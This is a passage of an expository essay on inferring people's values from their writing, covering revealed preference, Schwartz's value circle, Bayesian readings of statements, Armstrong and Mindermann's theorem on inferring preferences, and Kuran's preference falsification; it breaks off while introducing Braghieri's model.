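# Inferring human values from written opinion, narrative and stated ideals

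## Values, preferences and ideals, and the texts that express them

A value is a general standard or goal that a person treats as important across many situations, such as honesty, security or the welfare of one's children. People write about their values in letters to newspapers, diaries, application essays, memoirs, obituaries and the preambles of constitutions. Psychologists, economists, historians and philosophers use such writing to infer what its writer, or the group behind it, cares about. The inference is uncertain because people often write for reasons other than to record their values, and because they do not always act on the values they express.

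Suppose a man writes that his family matters most to him, and he works seventy hours a week. Many readers will immediately take his hours as evidence against his claim. Whether they are depends on several distinctions that the everyday phrase "what he wants" blurs.

### The basic terms

The psychologist Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, describes values as emotionally charged beliefs that move people to act and serve as standards for judging actions, policies and other people. Values are also abstract. A father who dislikes his daughter's boyfriend has an attitude towards one person, but if he puts loyalty to kin ahead of most other things at work, in politics and among friends, he has a value. Finally, each person ranks their values. Few people would deny that family matters, so knowing how highly the father ranks loyalty to kin is more informative than knowing that he values it.

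A preference is narrower than a value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines it as a person's comparative evaluation, such as ranking X above Y. A stated preference is what a person says or writes that they want or would choose. For example, a commuter might tick a box saying she would cycle to work if the council built a lane. A revealed preference is the ranking of options that an observer infers from a person's choices. If the council builds the lane and the commuter still drives every morning, the observer concludes that she ranks driving above cycling.

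A stated ideal is a standard that a person or group declares it ought to meet, whether or not it does. A hospital that posts a notice promising to see every patient within four hours has stated an ideal, and a five-hour wait does not show that the notice was insincere. A second-order preference is a preference about which preferences to have or to act on. The usual example is a smoker who wants a cigarette but wishes he did not. Philosophers have based theories of the self on such cases.

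The man's sentence could express almost any of these. He may be reporting a value, saying he would rather be at home than at the office, declaring how a father ought to live, or wishing he cared less about his job.

### Revealed preference and Sen's objections

One response to this ambiguity is to ignore the sentence and look at how the person spends their time. Economists have a developed theory of how to do this, and its difficulties explain why what people write is still worth reading.

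The theory of consumer choice began in the 1870s, when economists understood utility as felt pleasure. Hands recounts in *The Road to Rationalization* that economists of the 1930s and 1940s gave up measuring amounts of pleasure and kept only rankings of better and worse. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed going further and "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis". He would start from people's choices and define preference as whatever ranking one could construct from them.

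Suppose a person chooses repeatedly from various sets of options, and may choose different options from the same set on different occasions. Option x ranks at least as high as option y if the person ever chooses x from a set that also contains y. Samuelson's consistency condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference, then requires that if the person chooses y from any set containing both, they also sometimes choose x from that set.

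Suppose a diner chooses fish when she could have had lamb, and lamb when she could have had stew. If all three are on one menu and stew is among the dishes she chooses, the axiom requires that lamb is too, and if lamb is, then fish is. She must choose at least one dish, so fish is among her choices and ranks at least as high as stew. The ranking is therefore transitive. It is also complete, because she will choose at least one dish from any pair. An observer who saw her choose from every possible menu could rank all the dishes, and her choice from each menu would be whichever ranks highest.

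This derivation does not mention wanting, enjoying or approving. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* describes the ordering in revealed preference theory as only a formal representation of choice behaviour. How far Samuelson meant to exclude mental states is open to dispute. Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, argues that Samuelson advocated ordinal utility from about mid-1938, and that the common picture of him as a committed behaviourist is misleading. The idea that choices reveal preferences has spread well beyond economics. Edelman (2021) observes that product designers and policymakers treat clicks, purchases and votes as the gold standard of what people want.

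If the working father kept his seventy-hour job when he could have had a forty-hour one, the theory implies only that he ranks the seventy-hour job above the other. The theorem does not establish that he ranks work above family.

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen wrote critically about this gap for two decades. In *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, Sen (1973) argued that the revealed preference approach still depends on underlying preferences, because it assumes that choices reveal them. Whether people's choices do reveal their preferences is then a question about people, which no theorem can answer.

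The most obvious obstacle is that choices also depend on beliefs. Hausman, in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, gives the example of Romeo, who finds Juliet apparently dead and takes poison. He could in fact have eloped with her, so his choice, read strictly, implies that he preferred death to elopement. But he did not know that she was alive. The father may likewise believe that his firm would dismiss him if he went home at five. If he is wrong, his hours reflect a mistake and are weak evidence of how he ranks work and family.

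A defender can answer that economists use "preference" in a technical sense, on which Romeo did prefer death. Hausman replies that they do not stick to that sense. When Donald Trump was elected, shares in private prisons rose, because Hillary Clinton had proposed closing them. Economists explain the rise by what investors believed and by their preference for higher returns, yet investors cannot choose a higher return directly. The explanation therefore relies on preference in the ordinary sense, a state of mind that leads to action only together with beliefs. This seems right, and it means that anyone who wants to compare people's conduct with their words has to interpret the conduct too.

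Commitments are another obstacle. Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, complained that economists give a person one preference ordering and expect it to reflect his interests, represent his welfare, summarise what he thinks he should do and describe what he does. Sen wrote that someone with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool". He contrasted sympathy, where another person's welfare affects one's own, with commitment, where a person acts for a reason other than what he expects to get out of it. A father who has promised his colleagues to see a project through may stay late, even though he gains nothing by it and wishes he were at home. Sen proposed a richer structure that includes metarankings, or rankings of rankings. These can describe a man who acts on one ordering but would rather act on another, which is close to a second-order preference.

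Politeness can lead people to break the weak axiom of revealed preference. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Erna politely declines the last apple in the basket at dinner and takes nothing, but she would have taken the apple if there had also been an orange. Her choices break the axiom because adding an orange she does not want changes her choice between the apple and nothing. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concluded more generally that nobody can tell whether a pattern of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as objectives, values or norms.

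One can try to preserve the axiom by describing the options more finely, so that "the last apple" and "an apple from a full basket" count as different options, but the same method can remove any inconsistency. Hausman cites the philosopher John Broome's proposed limit, which is to treat two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. To apply this limit, the observer must already have a view about what is worth caring about (here, politeness). The observer therefore needs some account of a person's reasons to infer a sensible ranking from their choices, and the person's writing is an obvious place to look for one.

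There is no agreement on what a preference is. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend the view that preferences are real mental phenomena, comparable to unobservable entities such as electrons. Guala rejects both this view and behaviourism, and takes preferences to be dispositions that depend on beliefs. An observer can attribute a revealed preference to someone without settling this dispute, as long as nobody mistakes that preference for everything the person values.

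### Schwartz's ten values

Comparing the father's sentence with his hours also requires a common vocabulary. Psychologists most widely use Schwartz's, which identifies ten basic values by the goal each expresses. The table lists them in their order around a circle, so the last value is next to the first.

| Value | Central goal | Region of the circle |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |
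| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Between openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Personal success by social standards | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break social expectations | Conservation |
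| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | Welfare of the people one is in frequent contact with | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | Understanding and protection of all people and of nature | Self-transcendence |

Neighbouring values are compatible because acting on one tends to serve the other. Personal success, for example, helps a person gain social position, and social position helps them succeed. Values on opposite sides conflict. Stimulation opposes tradition because pursuing novelty undermines old customs. Schwartz (2022) holds that people everywhere experience two main conflicts, one between openness to change and conservation, and the other between self-enhancement and self-transcendence.

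The circle also implies that if an attitude is most strongly associated with one value, its association with the others should weaken step by step around the circle in both directions. In the European Social Survey of 2002–3, more than 35,000 people said how far they agreed that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. People who gave more weight to universalism and hedonism tended to agree, while those who gave more weight to conformity and tradition tended to disagree, much as Schwartz expected.

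Schwartz reports support for the structure in samples from 67 nations. He concedes that there is no definitive test of whether ten values are enough. The best evidence that they are comes from researchers in 18 countries, who added items they thought the survey had missed and found that these fitted the existing ten. A later revision, *Refining the theory of basic individual values* (2012), divides the circle into 19 values and largely keeps the original order. Some measurements in later sections use the ten values and others use the 19.

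In this theory, two values conflict if a single act cannot serve both. A person can still rate both highly and pursue them at different times. Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*, therefore distinguish value traits (what is important to a person in general) from value states (what is important to them during a particular activity).

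On this scheme the father's sentence belongs under benevolence, which covers care for the people close to oneself. His hours look like achievement, since the 19-value version lists "Try to impress my boss by working extra hard" as a sample behaviour for that value. Schwartz's first example of a conflict is between these two values, because seeking success for oneself tends to get in the way of helping others who need it. This seems to confirm the suspicion about the man, unless overtime is one of the behaviours that Skimina and colleagues call "value-ambivalent", which may serve a value on one side of the circle for some people and an opposed value for others. In that case, some men work late to get ahead and others to pay for their children's schooling. A survey that pooled them could find no correlation between hours and either value, even though every man in it had acted on his values.

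### What the writer is doing

The sentence needs as much interpretation as the hours do, starting with what its writer was using it for. The words "family comes first" illustrate this in four settings.

A columnist who argues for longer parental leave may state a value as a premise. A good premise is one that her readers already accept, so the value she states is evidence about her readers as well as about her.

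In diaries, questionnaires and personal statements, writers report on themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how such reports can be treated either as further behaviour, to be considered alongside the writer's other choices, or as introspective reports from someone with privileged access to their own mind. Treating a report as behaviour means trying to explain why the writer chose those words, whereas treating it as introspection means judging whether it is true.

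A novelist may give the line to a character who neglects his children, and the reader then has to separate the values she depicts from those she endorses. A writer endorses a value when she approves of it herself, rather than only mentioning or depicting it. Memoirs raise the same difficulty in a milder form, because the narrator may no longer approve of the person he was.

Wedding vows and company statements of principles declare ideals. They describe how the couple or the company ought to behave, so checking them against past conduct partly mistakes their purpose. It is fairer to ask whether the speakers accept that others may hold them to their words.

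Many texts combine opinion, narrative and stated ideals. An obituary tells the story of a life, praises it and presents it as a standard for the living, and its writer is describing someone else's values.

### The working father

Four explanations fit a man who writes that his family comes first but works seventy hours a week. He may be lying because readers think well of family men, when his career in fact matters more to him. He may be failing, if he sincerely puts his family first but does not live up to that standard. He may be aspiring, if he endorses putting them first and is trying to, but does not yet do it reliably. Or he may be providing for them, in which case the long week is how he looks after his family and his actions match what he wrote.

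We can't tell these four men apart by the sentence, since the liar in particular has every reason to write what the honest man would write, or by the timetable, since they all work the same hours. Combining the two doesn't help, because each explanation was framed to account for both. More evidence of the same kind hardly helps either, because a second year of seventy-hour weeks is about what we would expect from both the liar and the provider. More than one explanation can also apply to the same man, who may take on the hours to pay a mortgage and then find that he prefers the office.

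It would help to know what he would do if his employer offered him the same pay for forty hours. The provider would presumably accept and go home, and the liar would find reasons to stay. The man who had been failing might accept with relief and then drift back to his desk. But until somebody makes the offer, his choice is hypothetical, and as Hausman points out, one can predict hypothetical choices but cannot observe them. His response would also depend on his beliefs, for instance on whether he thought the offer was a test of his ambition. An interviewer could ask him what he would do, but would then have to interpret his answer as well.

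## Why words alone do not settle what their writer values

The sentence "my family comes first" fits all four explanations of the working father, but it may fit some better than others. If a man who puts his career first would write it less often than a man who puts his family first, a reader who sees it should become somewhat more confident that the father means it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the size of the change.

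### Bayes' rule applied to a sentence

Take a simpler case, a man who writes "I care about animals". Before seeing the sentence, the reader gives some probability to his caring about animals, which is her prior. She then needs two more numbers, namely how likely he is to write the sentence if he cares and how likely he is to write it if he does not. Bayes' rule combines them:

P(cares | sentence) = P(sentence | cares) × P(cares) ÷ P(sentence)

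Here P(sentence) is the overall probability that he writes the sentence, whether he cares or not. The strength of the evidence depends only on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the sentence is if he cares than if he does not. If the ratio is 1, she should not change her mind.

Suppose a reader thinks the probability that a writer cares about animals is 0.4, and then reads a sentence in which he says he does. If his audience approves of caring about animals, people who care write such a sentence with probability 0.9 and people who don't care write it with probability 0.6. The two groups contribute 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 and 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 to P(sentence), so the probability that he cares rises only to 0.36 / 0.72 = 0.5. If his audience is hostile, the two groups write the sentence with probabilities 0.5 and 0.05. Their contributions are then 0.20 and 0.03, and the probability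 that he cares rises to 0.20 / 0.23, or about 0.87. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

| Audience | Carers write it | Others write it | Likelihood ratio | P(cares) if he writes it | P(cares) if he does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Hostile | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.87 | 0.26 |

Words that express a value are much better evidence that the writer holds it when the audience is hostile than when it is sympathetic, because few people would say them to a hostile audience without meaning them. Silence is better evidence when the audience is sympathetic. A man who says nothing about animals to a room of animal lovers gives stronger evidence of indifference than one who keeps quiet among people who would mock him for caring.

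The reader also has to consider the writer's beliefs and purpose. A letter opposing a ban on hen cages could come from someone who does not care about hens, from someone who cares but thinks that hens in open barns peck each other to death, or from an egg industry spokesman who has no personal view. To estimate how likely someone who cares about animals would be to write the letter, the reader has to average over the beliefs and aims such a writer might have.

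Some sentences are better evidence of their writer's values than others, whatever the audience. A reader commenting on the essay *Using lying to detect human values* called "I value animals" pretty worthless and thought "I value animals more than economic growth" would be more informative. Bayes' rule supports this, because almost anyone can affirm the first sentence, but someone who ranks growth higher has a reason not to write the second.

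All this assumes that the reader knows the likelihoods. A researcher might try to estimate them by collecting statements from people who care about animals and people who do not, but would need a way to tell the two groups apart. The researcher could use diets, donations or questionnaire answers, but each is open to the same doubts as evidence of caring. Suppose another reader thinks that people who advertise their compassion mostly lack it, and so swaps the first pair of figures, giving carers 0.6 and others 0.9. The sentence now lowers her probability that the writer cares from 0.4 to about 0.31, even though both readers have applied the rule correctly.

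### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that no amount of evidence about the man's behaviour could show which reader was right without further assumptions. Their field is inverse reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning that tries to infer an agent's goals from its actions, but the argument applies to anyone who tries to infer another person's goals by watching them.

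A person's policy, π, specifies what they would do in every possible situation. A reward function, R, represents what the person wants by giving each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. A planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy, so it contains all the person's reasoning, biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the person's behaviour if applying the planner to the reward function produces the policy, or p(R) = π. The observer wants to work back from π to R.

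Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the observer already knows a person's whole policy, π, and can therefore predict everything the person will do. Even then, every reward function is compatible with the behaviour, because any reward function R can be paired with a planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives.

Three pairs are especially easy to construct.

| Account of the person | Reward function | Planner |
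|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for everything else | Picks the action with the highest reward |
| Anti-rational | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for everything else | Picks the action with the lowest reward |
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Produces the same behaviour whatever the reward |

Three different accounts of what the working father wants predict his week perfectly. On the rational account, he is at his desk at nine in the evening because he wants to be. On the anti-rational account, he hates being there and always does what he hates. On the indifferent account, he wants nothing and simply works.

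The usual way to exclude silly accounts like these is Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, but all three are close to the simplest available. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program that produces a compatible pair needs only one more short instruction, which applies the planner to the reward function, to produce the policy. The policy is therefore barely more complex than the simplest compatible pair, and a few more short instructions turn it into any of the three silly accounts.

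The same method can reverse a sensible account. Suppose the father loves his family but gives too much weight to the nearest deadline. If we put a minus sign in front of his reward function and another in front of his planner, we get a man who wants his family to suffer but plans as if he wanted the opposite, so he behaves exactly as the loving father does. The two minus signs add almost nothing to the length of the program, so a preference for simplicity gives us almost no reason to choose one account over the other.

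The result holds only for what Armstrong and Mindermann call reasonable languages, in which operations like negation can be written briefly. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the sensible account is a single symbol.

They also conjecture that the sensible account is considerably more complex than the silly ones. They argue that a sensible account has to specify each bias exactly. In anchoring experiments, for example, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed what people would pay for goods, and the account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also argue that people disagree about what is rational, across cultures and even with their own earlier judgements, so a sensible account must contain information that is not in the behaviour. These arguments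 show that the sensible account is complicated, but not that it is more complicated than the shortest program for the behaviour. If people really do act on goals that they pursue imperfectly, that program might well contain the sensible account. The conjecture could therefore be false, but the argument about minus signs does not depend on it.

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the problem with a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, kings over tens, and loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. That is improbable, but Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls. Perhaps she wants the money and judges from the odds that she will win. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, hopes to flatter him by letting him win a large pot, and has concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, yet each leads her to call. In practice we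 would watch what Alice did when she knew Bob's cards, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that interpreting that behaviour already requires many assumptions about people.

### Texts are behaviour too

The theorem applies to what Alice writes and says as well as how she bets, because writing and speaking are also actions. A complete policy already includes every sentence she would write in every setting, including her answer to the question "Which did you want, Bob or the money?", so asking her does not remove the need to guess what she wants.

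The three silly accounts therefore have counterparts for the man who wrote "I care about animals". He may value only having written those words to those readers. He may want the opposite of everything his words would ordinarily express, and always act against what he wants. Or his words may have no connection with anything he wants. He could add "I really mean it", but each account is consistent with that sentence too. Each would also be consistent with a shelf of his letters, if the reader assumed nothing about how his values lead him to write.

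In Bayes' rule, the figures of 0.9 and 0.6 already depend on assumptions about the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann state formally that the probability of a policy given a reward function is undefined until one assigns probabilities to planners. A reader can learn about a writer's values from a text only if she starts with some such assumptions.

Texts can still be useful for prediction. A reader who has seen a columnist's last hundred articles may forecast the next one very well without deciding what he values. It is harder for her to work out what he cares about, which she may need to know if she has to act on his behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier proof by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever she does, there is some reward function under which she falls short of the best result by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

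### Normative assumptions

People nonetheless judge what others want all the time, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation and that go beyond a preference for simple explanations. They call these normative assumptions, which specify which facts about a person count as their values.

Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give some examples of assumptions about people. They include that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry and not having a good time, that moral values matter more than tastes, and that a person's unconscious prejudices are not part of what they would want to be. The assumption about anger is so obvious that hardly anyone would think to state it, but plenty of people would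 dispute the one about prejudices. Gorman and Armstrong think writing out a full list of such assumptions by hand would be prohibitively complex.

Taking "I care about animals" at face value assumes that people usually know what they care about and report it unless they have a reason not to. Both assumptions are reasonable starting points, but each fails often enough to need checking.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe their result as an instance of Hume's argument that one cannot derive an "ought" from an "is". Armstrong goes further in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, where he claims that it is an interpretation, not a fact about the world, that a person has certain preferences. He compares this with what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance, in which we treat something as a rational agent in order to predict what it will do. We interpret people's preferences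 to find out what would satisfy them instead. Armstrong thinks the interpretation feels like plain fact because evolution gave people similar equipment for understanding one another. That equipment also makes "Thor is angry" seem a simpler explanation of lightning than electromagnetism, although an angry god is far more complex to specify.

A reader of the essay objected that they do prefer a happy life to a life of pure agony, and that anyone who denies this is factually wrong. They compared preferences to temperature, where hotter things are still hotter even if we assign them lower numbers. Armstrong replied that an observer without human empathy would not find any specific set of preferences in us, and that it is enough for preferences to exist in a subjective sense.

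The objection seems right that a person's behaviour can fit many accounts of their preferences even if only one is correct. But the objector knows their own preference by having it, and a reader of their letters cannot know it that way. The theorem limits what the reader can infer from behaviour, whether or not there is a fact about which account is correct.

### Charity in interpretation

Philosophers of language had met a similar problem decades earlier, when they asked how one could understand a complete stranger. In *Radical interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his history and what he would have done in other circumstances. The interpreter must work out from these facts what Karl believes, what he wants and what his words mean.

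Lewis proposed several principles to guide her. Under the principle of charity, she credits Karl with the beliefs and desires that we would have in his place, given a shared way of learning from evidence and shared basic values. Under the rationalisation principle, she chooses beliefs and desires that make sense of what he does. If he raises his arm, for example, she credits him with beliefs and desires that made raising it a good idea. A principle of truthfulness connects his beliefs to his language, because speakers generally try to say what is true.

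These principles exclude all the silly accounts. Charity removes the indifferent and rational accounts, because nobody in Karl's place would want nothing at all, or want only to make whatever movements he happens to make. Rationalisation removes the anti-rational one. The principles succeed because they are substantial normative assumptions. Lewis also prefers that the interpreter first use Karl's conduct to form a view of his attitudes, and only then use those attitudes to decide what his sentences mean.

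Charity can mislead someone who wants to discover a writer's values, because it assumes that his basic values resemble the interpreter's. Suppose an animal lover reads the diary of a seventeenth-century farmer who mentions his oxen on every page. Charity inclines her to find affection there, when he may have been tracking the condition of valuable property. Lewis's phrase "in his place" helps a little, because she should ask what she would want if she had his upbringing and depended on oxen for her living. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) acknowledged that he had stated the problem in an "unduly individualistic way", as if Karl were the only one of his kind. Following that correction, the animal lover could read other farmers' diaries to see whether this one mentions his oxen unusually often.

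Donald Davidson's version starts from something closer to written text. In a passage quoted in *A New Approach to Charity*, he proposes that the basic evidence should be that people accept certain sentences as true. The interpreter then looks for meanings that make the speakers mostly right, since without a good deal of agreement she could not identify what she and the speakers disagree about. But a man can write "I care about animals" to please his readers without accepting it as true. The reader therefore has to decide that the writer is sincere before she can use Davidson's evidence, and in this case his sincerity is most of what she wanted to know.

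Charity therefore helps us rule out absurd interpretations more than it helps us choose between sensible ones. The working father may be lying, failing to live up to his ideal, describing what he aspires to, or working to provide for his family, and we can easily imagine ourselves in any of these positions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes a more radical conclusion from this literature, that there can never be a single correct way to determine what a person means and believes.

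### Models of error and temptation

Another approach is to describe people's mistakes explicitly and infer them together with their preferences. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) begins with someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model that assumes he does what he wants, apart from random mistakes, may predict his smoking well and still be wrong about what he values.

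Their model allows for false beliefs and for one kind of inconsistency. It divides the value of a reward that is d days away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. With k = 1, a person will take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, because the $110 is worth only $55 to them now. They will also prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but change their mind when the thirtieth day arrives. The model distinguishes naive people, who do not foresee this change, from sophisticated people, who foresee it and plan around it.

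Evans and colleagues apply this to people walking to lunch. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe, but it passes a donut shop and she ends up there instead. Beth takes a longer route to the cafe that avoids the donut shop. If Alice had simply wanted a donut, she could have gone to a nearer branch, so her route suggests that she set out for the cafe and gave in to temptation. Beth's detour suggests that she wanted the cafe and knew she might give in too. Her route could also reflect a false belief, since she may have been heading to a noodle shop along the way that she didn't know was closed.

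In one test, a person ate at the donut shop twice and reached the cafe once, by the long route. A model that does not allow for inconsistency infers that the person prefers donuts. Evans and colleagues' model gave a probability of 0.59 that they prefer the cafe. Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54% agreed, with a margin of error of 7 points. Evans and colleagues present this as the model matching human judgement, but the margin includes an even split, so the result is only weak evidence that people reason this way. Another experiment, with 120 people, gives better support. They had already seen signs that the walker preferred the cafe, and they rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's walk and avoiding it as the best explanation of Beth's.

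The method suits texts because writers often mention their beliefs and temptations. A diary entry that reads "went the long way round again so as not to pass the shop" would remove much of the doubt about Beth. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies, because the model makes a normative assumption when it counts a person's preferences before discounting as what they really want and treats the pull of the nearby donut as interference. Somebody who thought that people show their true selves in the moment could fit the same walks and conclude that Alice really wants donuts and has a habit of making virtuous plans. Evans and colleagues used human judgement as the standard for their model, and list finding an alternative standard as a priority for further work.

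### Writers who are still finding out

Alice and Beth know what they like, but a young woman whose diary is enthusiastic about medicine in March, law in June and carpentry in September may still be finding out. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer about such a person. It assumes that each option has a fixed value to her, which she discovers by trying it, and that the observer sees what she chooses but not how much she enjoys it.

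What an observer can infer about a person's values from her choices depends on how she learns. If he knows only that she is a no-regret learner, meaning that the average amount she loses by not choosing her best option shrinks towards zero, he can do well by guessing that her latest choice is her favourite, but he cannot learn how she ranks the rest. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this limit with the example of a person who chooses the same option every time. No amount of watching will reveal whether she values only that option or values all the options equally.

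The observer can recover more from a Boltzmann learner, who chooses better options more often but never exclusively. The probability that she picks an option is proportional to e^(βv), where v is her current estimate of its value and β measures how strongly these estimates affect her choices. As her estimates approach the truth, the frequencies of her choices reveal how much she values each option relative to the others. If β is 1 and in the long run she chooses carpentry twice as often as law, carpentry is worth about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) more to her than law. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that the observer's average error shrinks over time, although the guarantee is weaker for options she rarely tries.

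The two cases differ only in what the observer assumes about her learning, and he could not tell from her choices alone which assumption to make. His calculation also requires β. Abdel Sadek and colleagues concede that the Boltzmann model does not capture the limits of human reasoning, since a perfect Boltzmann learner would have to estimate the value of every option exactly. Diaries pose a further difficulty, because carpentry may come to matter to the young woman through the year she spent doing it, in which case there was no fixed value for her to discover.

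### Mental models and lies

If behaviour cannot identify values, one option is to look for them in people's mental models, as Armstrong proposes. When someone thinks "I wish I were rich" or "I'd better not go down that alley, I might get mugged", they compare two situations that differ in one respect and prefer one of them. Armstrong counts each such comparison as a small piece of the person's preferences, and he has a method for combining the pieces. The theorem does not rule this out, because two people can behave identically while thinking differently. In the poker example, Armstrong and Mindermann write out two procedures that Alice might be following. One estimates her chances from the cards and calls if she is likely to win. The other estimates them from Bob's behaviour and calls if she is likely to lose. Anyone who could see which procedure she was using would know whether she was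 trying to win or lose.

Armstrong acknowledges that this is also a normative assumption, since nothing forces us to identify a person's values with these comparisons. The assumption is attractive because it is close to what people ordinarily mean by wanting something. But nobody can yet read such comparisons directly from a brain, and even someone who could would have to establish which pattern of activity stood for "rich" and which for "mugged". For now, we learn about other people's mental models mainly from what they say and write, and asking people about their preferences may create some that they did not have before.

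*Using lying to detect human values* proposes using signs of lying to infer what people value. People who claim values that they plainly lack often grimace or hesitate, which Armstrong finds puzzling because nobody could check their claim even in principle. He thinks this happens because people carry a model of their own values, which makes those values feel like facts to them, so lying about values produces the same signs as lying about facts. One could therefore train a program to detect lies about facts, where the truth can be checked, and apply it to statements about values. The method depends on the normative assumption that the two kinds of lying are alike.

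The signs that Armstrong mentions are visible in a face, but few of them appear in written text, because a writer can revise a hesitant sentence until it reads smoothly. A reader of the essay raised the more serious objection that most people who claim values they obviously lack are not lying. They believe that they are kind or that they love animals, and they don't notice the conduct that contradicts this. Since they believe what they say, they would show no sign of lying.

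In the earlier example, people who do not care about animals write the sentence for the approving audience with probability 0.6. Suppose 0.4 of this comes from liars and 0.2 from people who are sincerely mistaken. If a perfect lie detector clears the writer, the probability that he cares rises from 0.5 to 0.75. But if all 0.6 comes from people who are sincerely mistaken, the same result leaves the probability at 0.5.

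Armstrong has a possible answer, because he holds that a person's model of their own values defines those values. On this view, the self-deceived man does value animals but fails to live up to his values. The objector would say that the man's conduct shows his real preferences and that his picture of himself is false. A lie detector cannot settle this disagreement, since the man would pass on either view.

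## What writers say when others will read it

In the example of the two audiences, people who did not care about animals were much more likely to claim that they did if their readers approved of caring. Social scientists have studied this effect in real life for decades and call it social desirability bias, the tendency to give the answer that others will approve of. It varies widely with the subject and the audience, and in ordinary surveys it is usually smaller than researchers expected.

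### Kuran's model of preference falsification

*Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), by the economist Timur Kuran, is an influential account of why people misstate their opinions. Kuran distinguishes a person's private preference, which they would express without social pressure, from their public preference, which they express to others. When social pressure makes someone express a preference they do not hold, he calls this preference falsification.

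In Kuran's model, a person takes the public position that gives them the highest total of three kinds of utility. Intrinsic utility comes from what the group decides. Reputational utility comes from how other people treat them for their position. Expressive utility comes from saying what they really think, and falls as their public position moves away from their private one. In a large group, one person's statement hardly affects the decision, so intrinsic utility is about the same whatever they say. They therefore weigh their reputation against the satisfaction of being truthful.

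Suppose a village newsletter asks ten householders to sign a statement either for or against the local fox hunt. Privately, seven oppose the hunt and three support it. Each householder gains one unit of reputational utility for every neighbour who takes the same public position. Telling the truth is worth 8 units each to two of the opponents, 6 to another, 4 to another and 2 to each of the remaining three. It is worth 6 to each supporter.

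If everyone expects their neighbours to back the hunt, an opponent gets 9 units from signing in favour and at most 8 from signing against. All ten therefore sign in favour, even though most of them privately oppose the hunt. An outsider who read the newsletter would think the whole village supported it.

Now suppose the hounds kill a cat belonging to one of the two most outspoken opponents, and being truthful becomes worth 10 units to her. The table shows what happens if the opponents reconsider one at a time.

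| Opponent | Value of being truthful | Neighbours already against | Total if she signs in favour | Total if she signs against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| Second | 8 | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Third | 6 | 2 | 7 | 8 |
| Fourth | 4 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Fifth | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Sixth | 2 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Seventh | 2 | 6 | 3 | 8 |

The public count changes from ten in favour to seven against, although six of the seven opponents feel as they did before. The three supporters still sign in favour, because that gives them 8 units and joining the majority would give them 7. Kuran used this kind of reasoning to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including many participants.

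The model shows that a majority can keep its opinion private, but not that any particular silence hides a majority. All ten householders would also have signed in favour if they all liked the hunt. Anyone with an unpopular opinion can claim that most people secretly share it, so the claim needs evidence of what people say when they aren't under social pressure.

### When readers allow for the pressure

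Kuran's villagers gain approval for the position they take, even if their neighbours suspect that they don't mean it. Braghieri (2024), in *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission*, considers readers who try to work out what the writer privately thinks. In his model, the writer chooses a statement x to maximise

ς × s × r × E(π | x) − c(x, π)

Here π is the writer's private opinion, on a scale where people think better of opinions with higher numbers, and E(π | x) is the audience's average estimate of that opinion after reading x. The sensitivity of the topic is s, the share of the audience that will learn of the statement is r, and ς measures how much this writer cares about their image. The last term, c(x, π), is the psychological discomfort of misrepresenting one's opinion, which grows with the size of the misrepresentation.

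Braghieri proves that everyone tells the truth if s × r is small enough. Above a certain level, some people shift their statements, always towards the more acceptable end.

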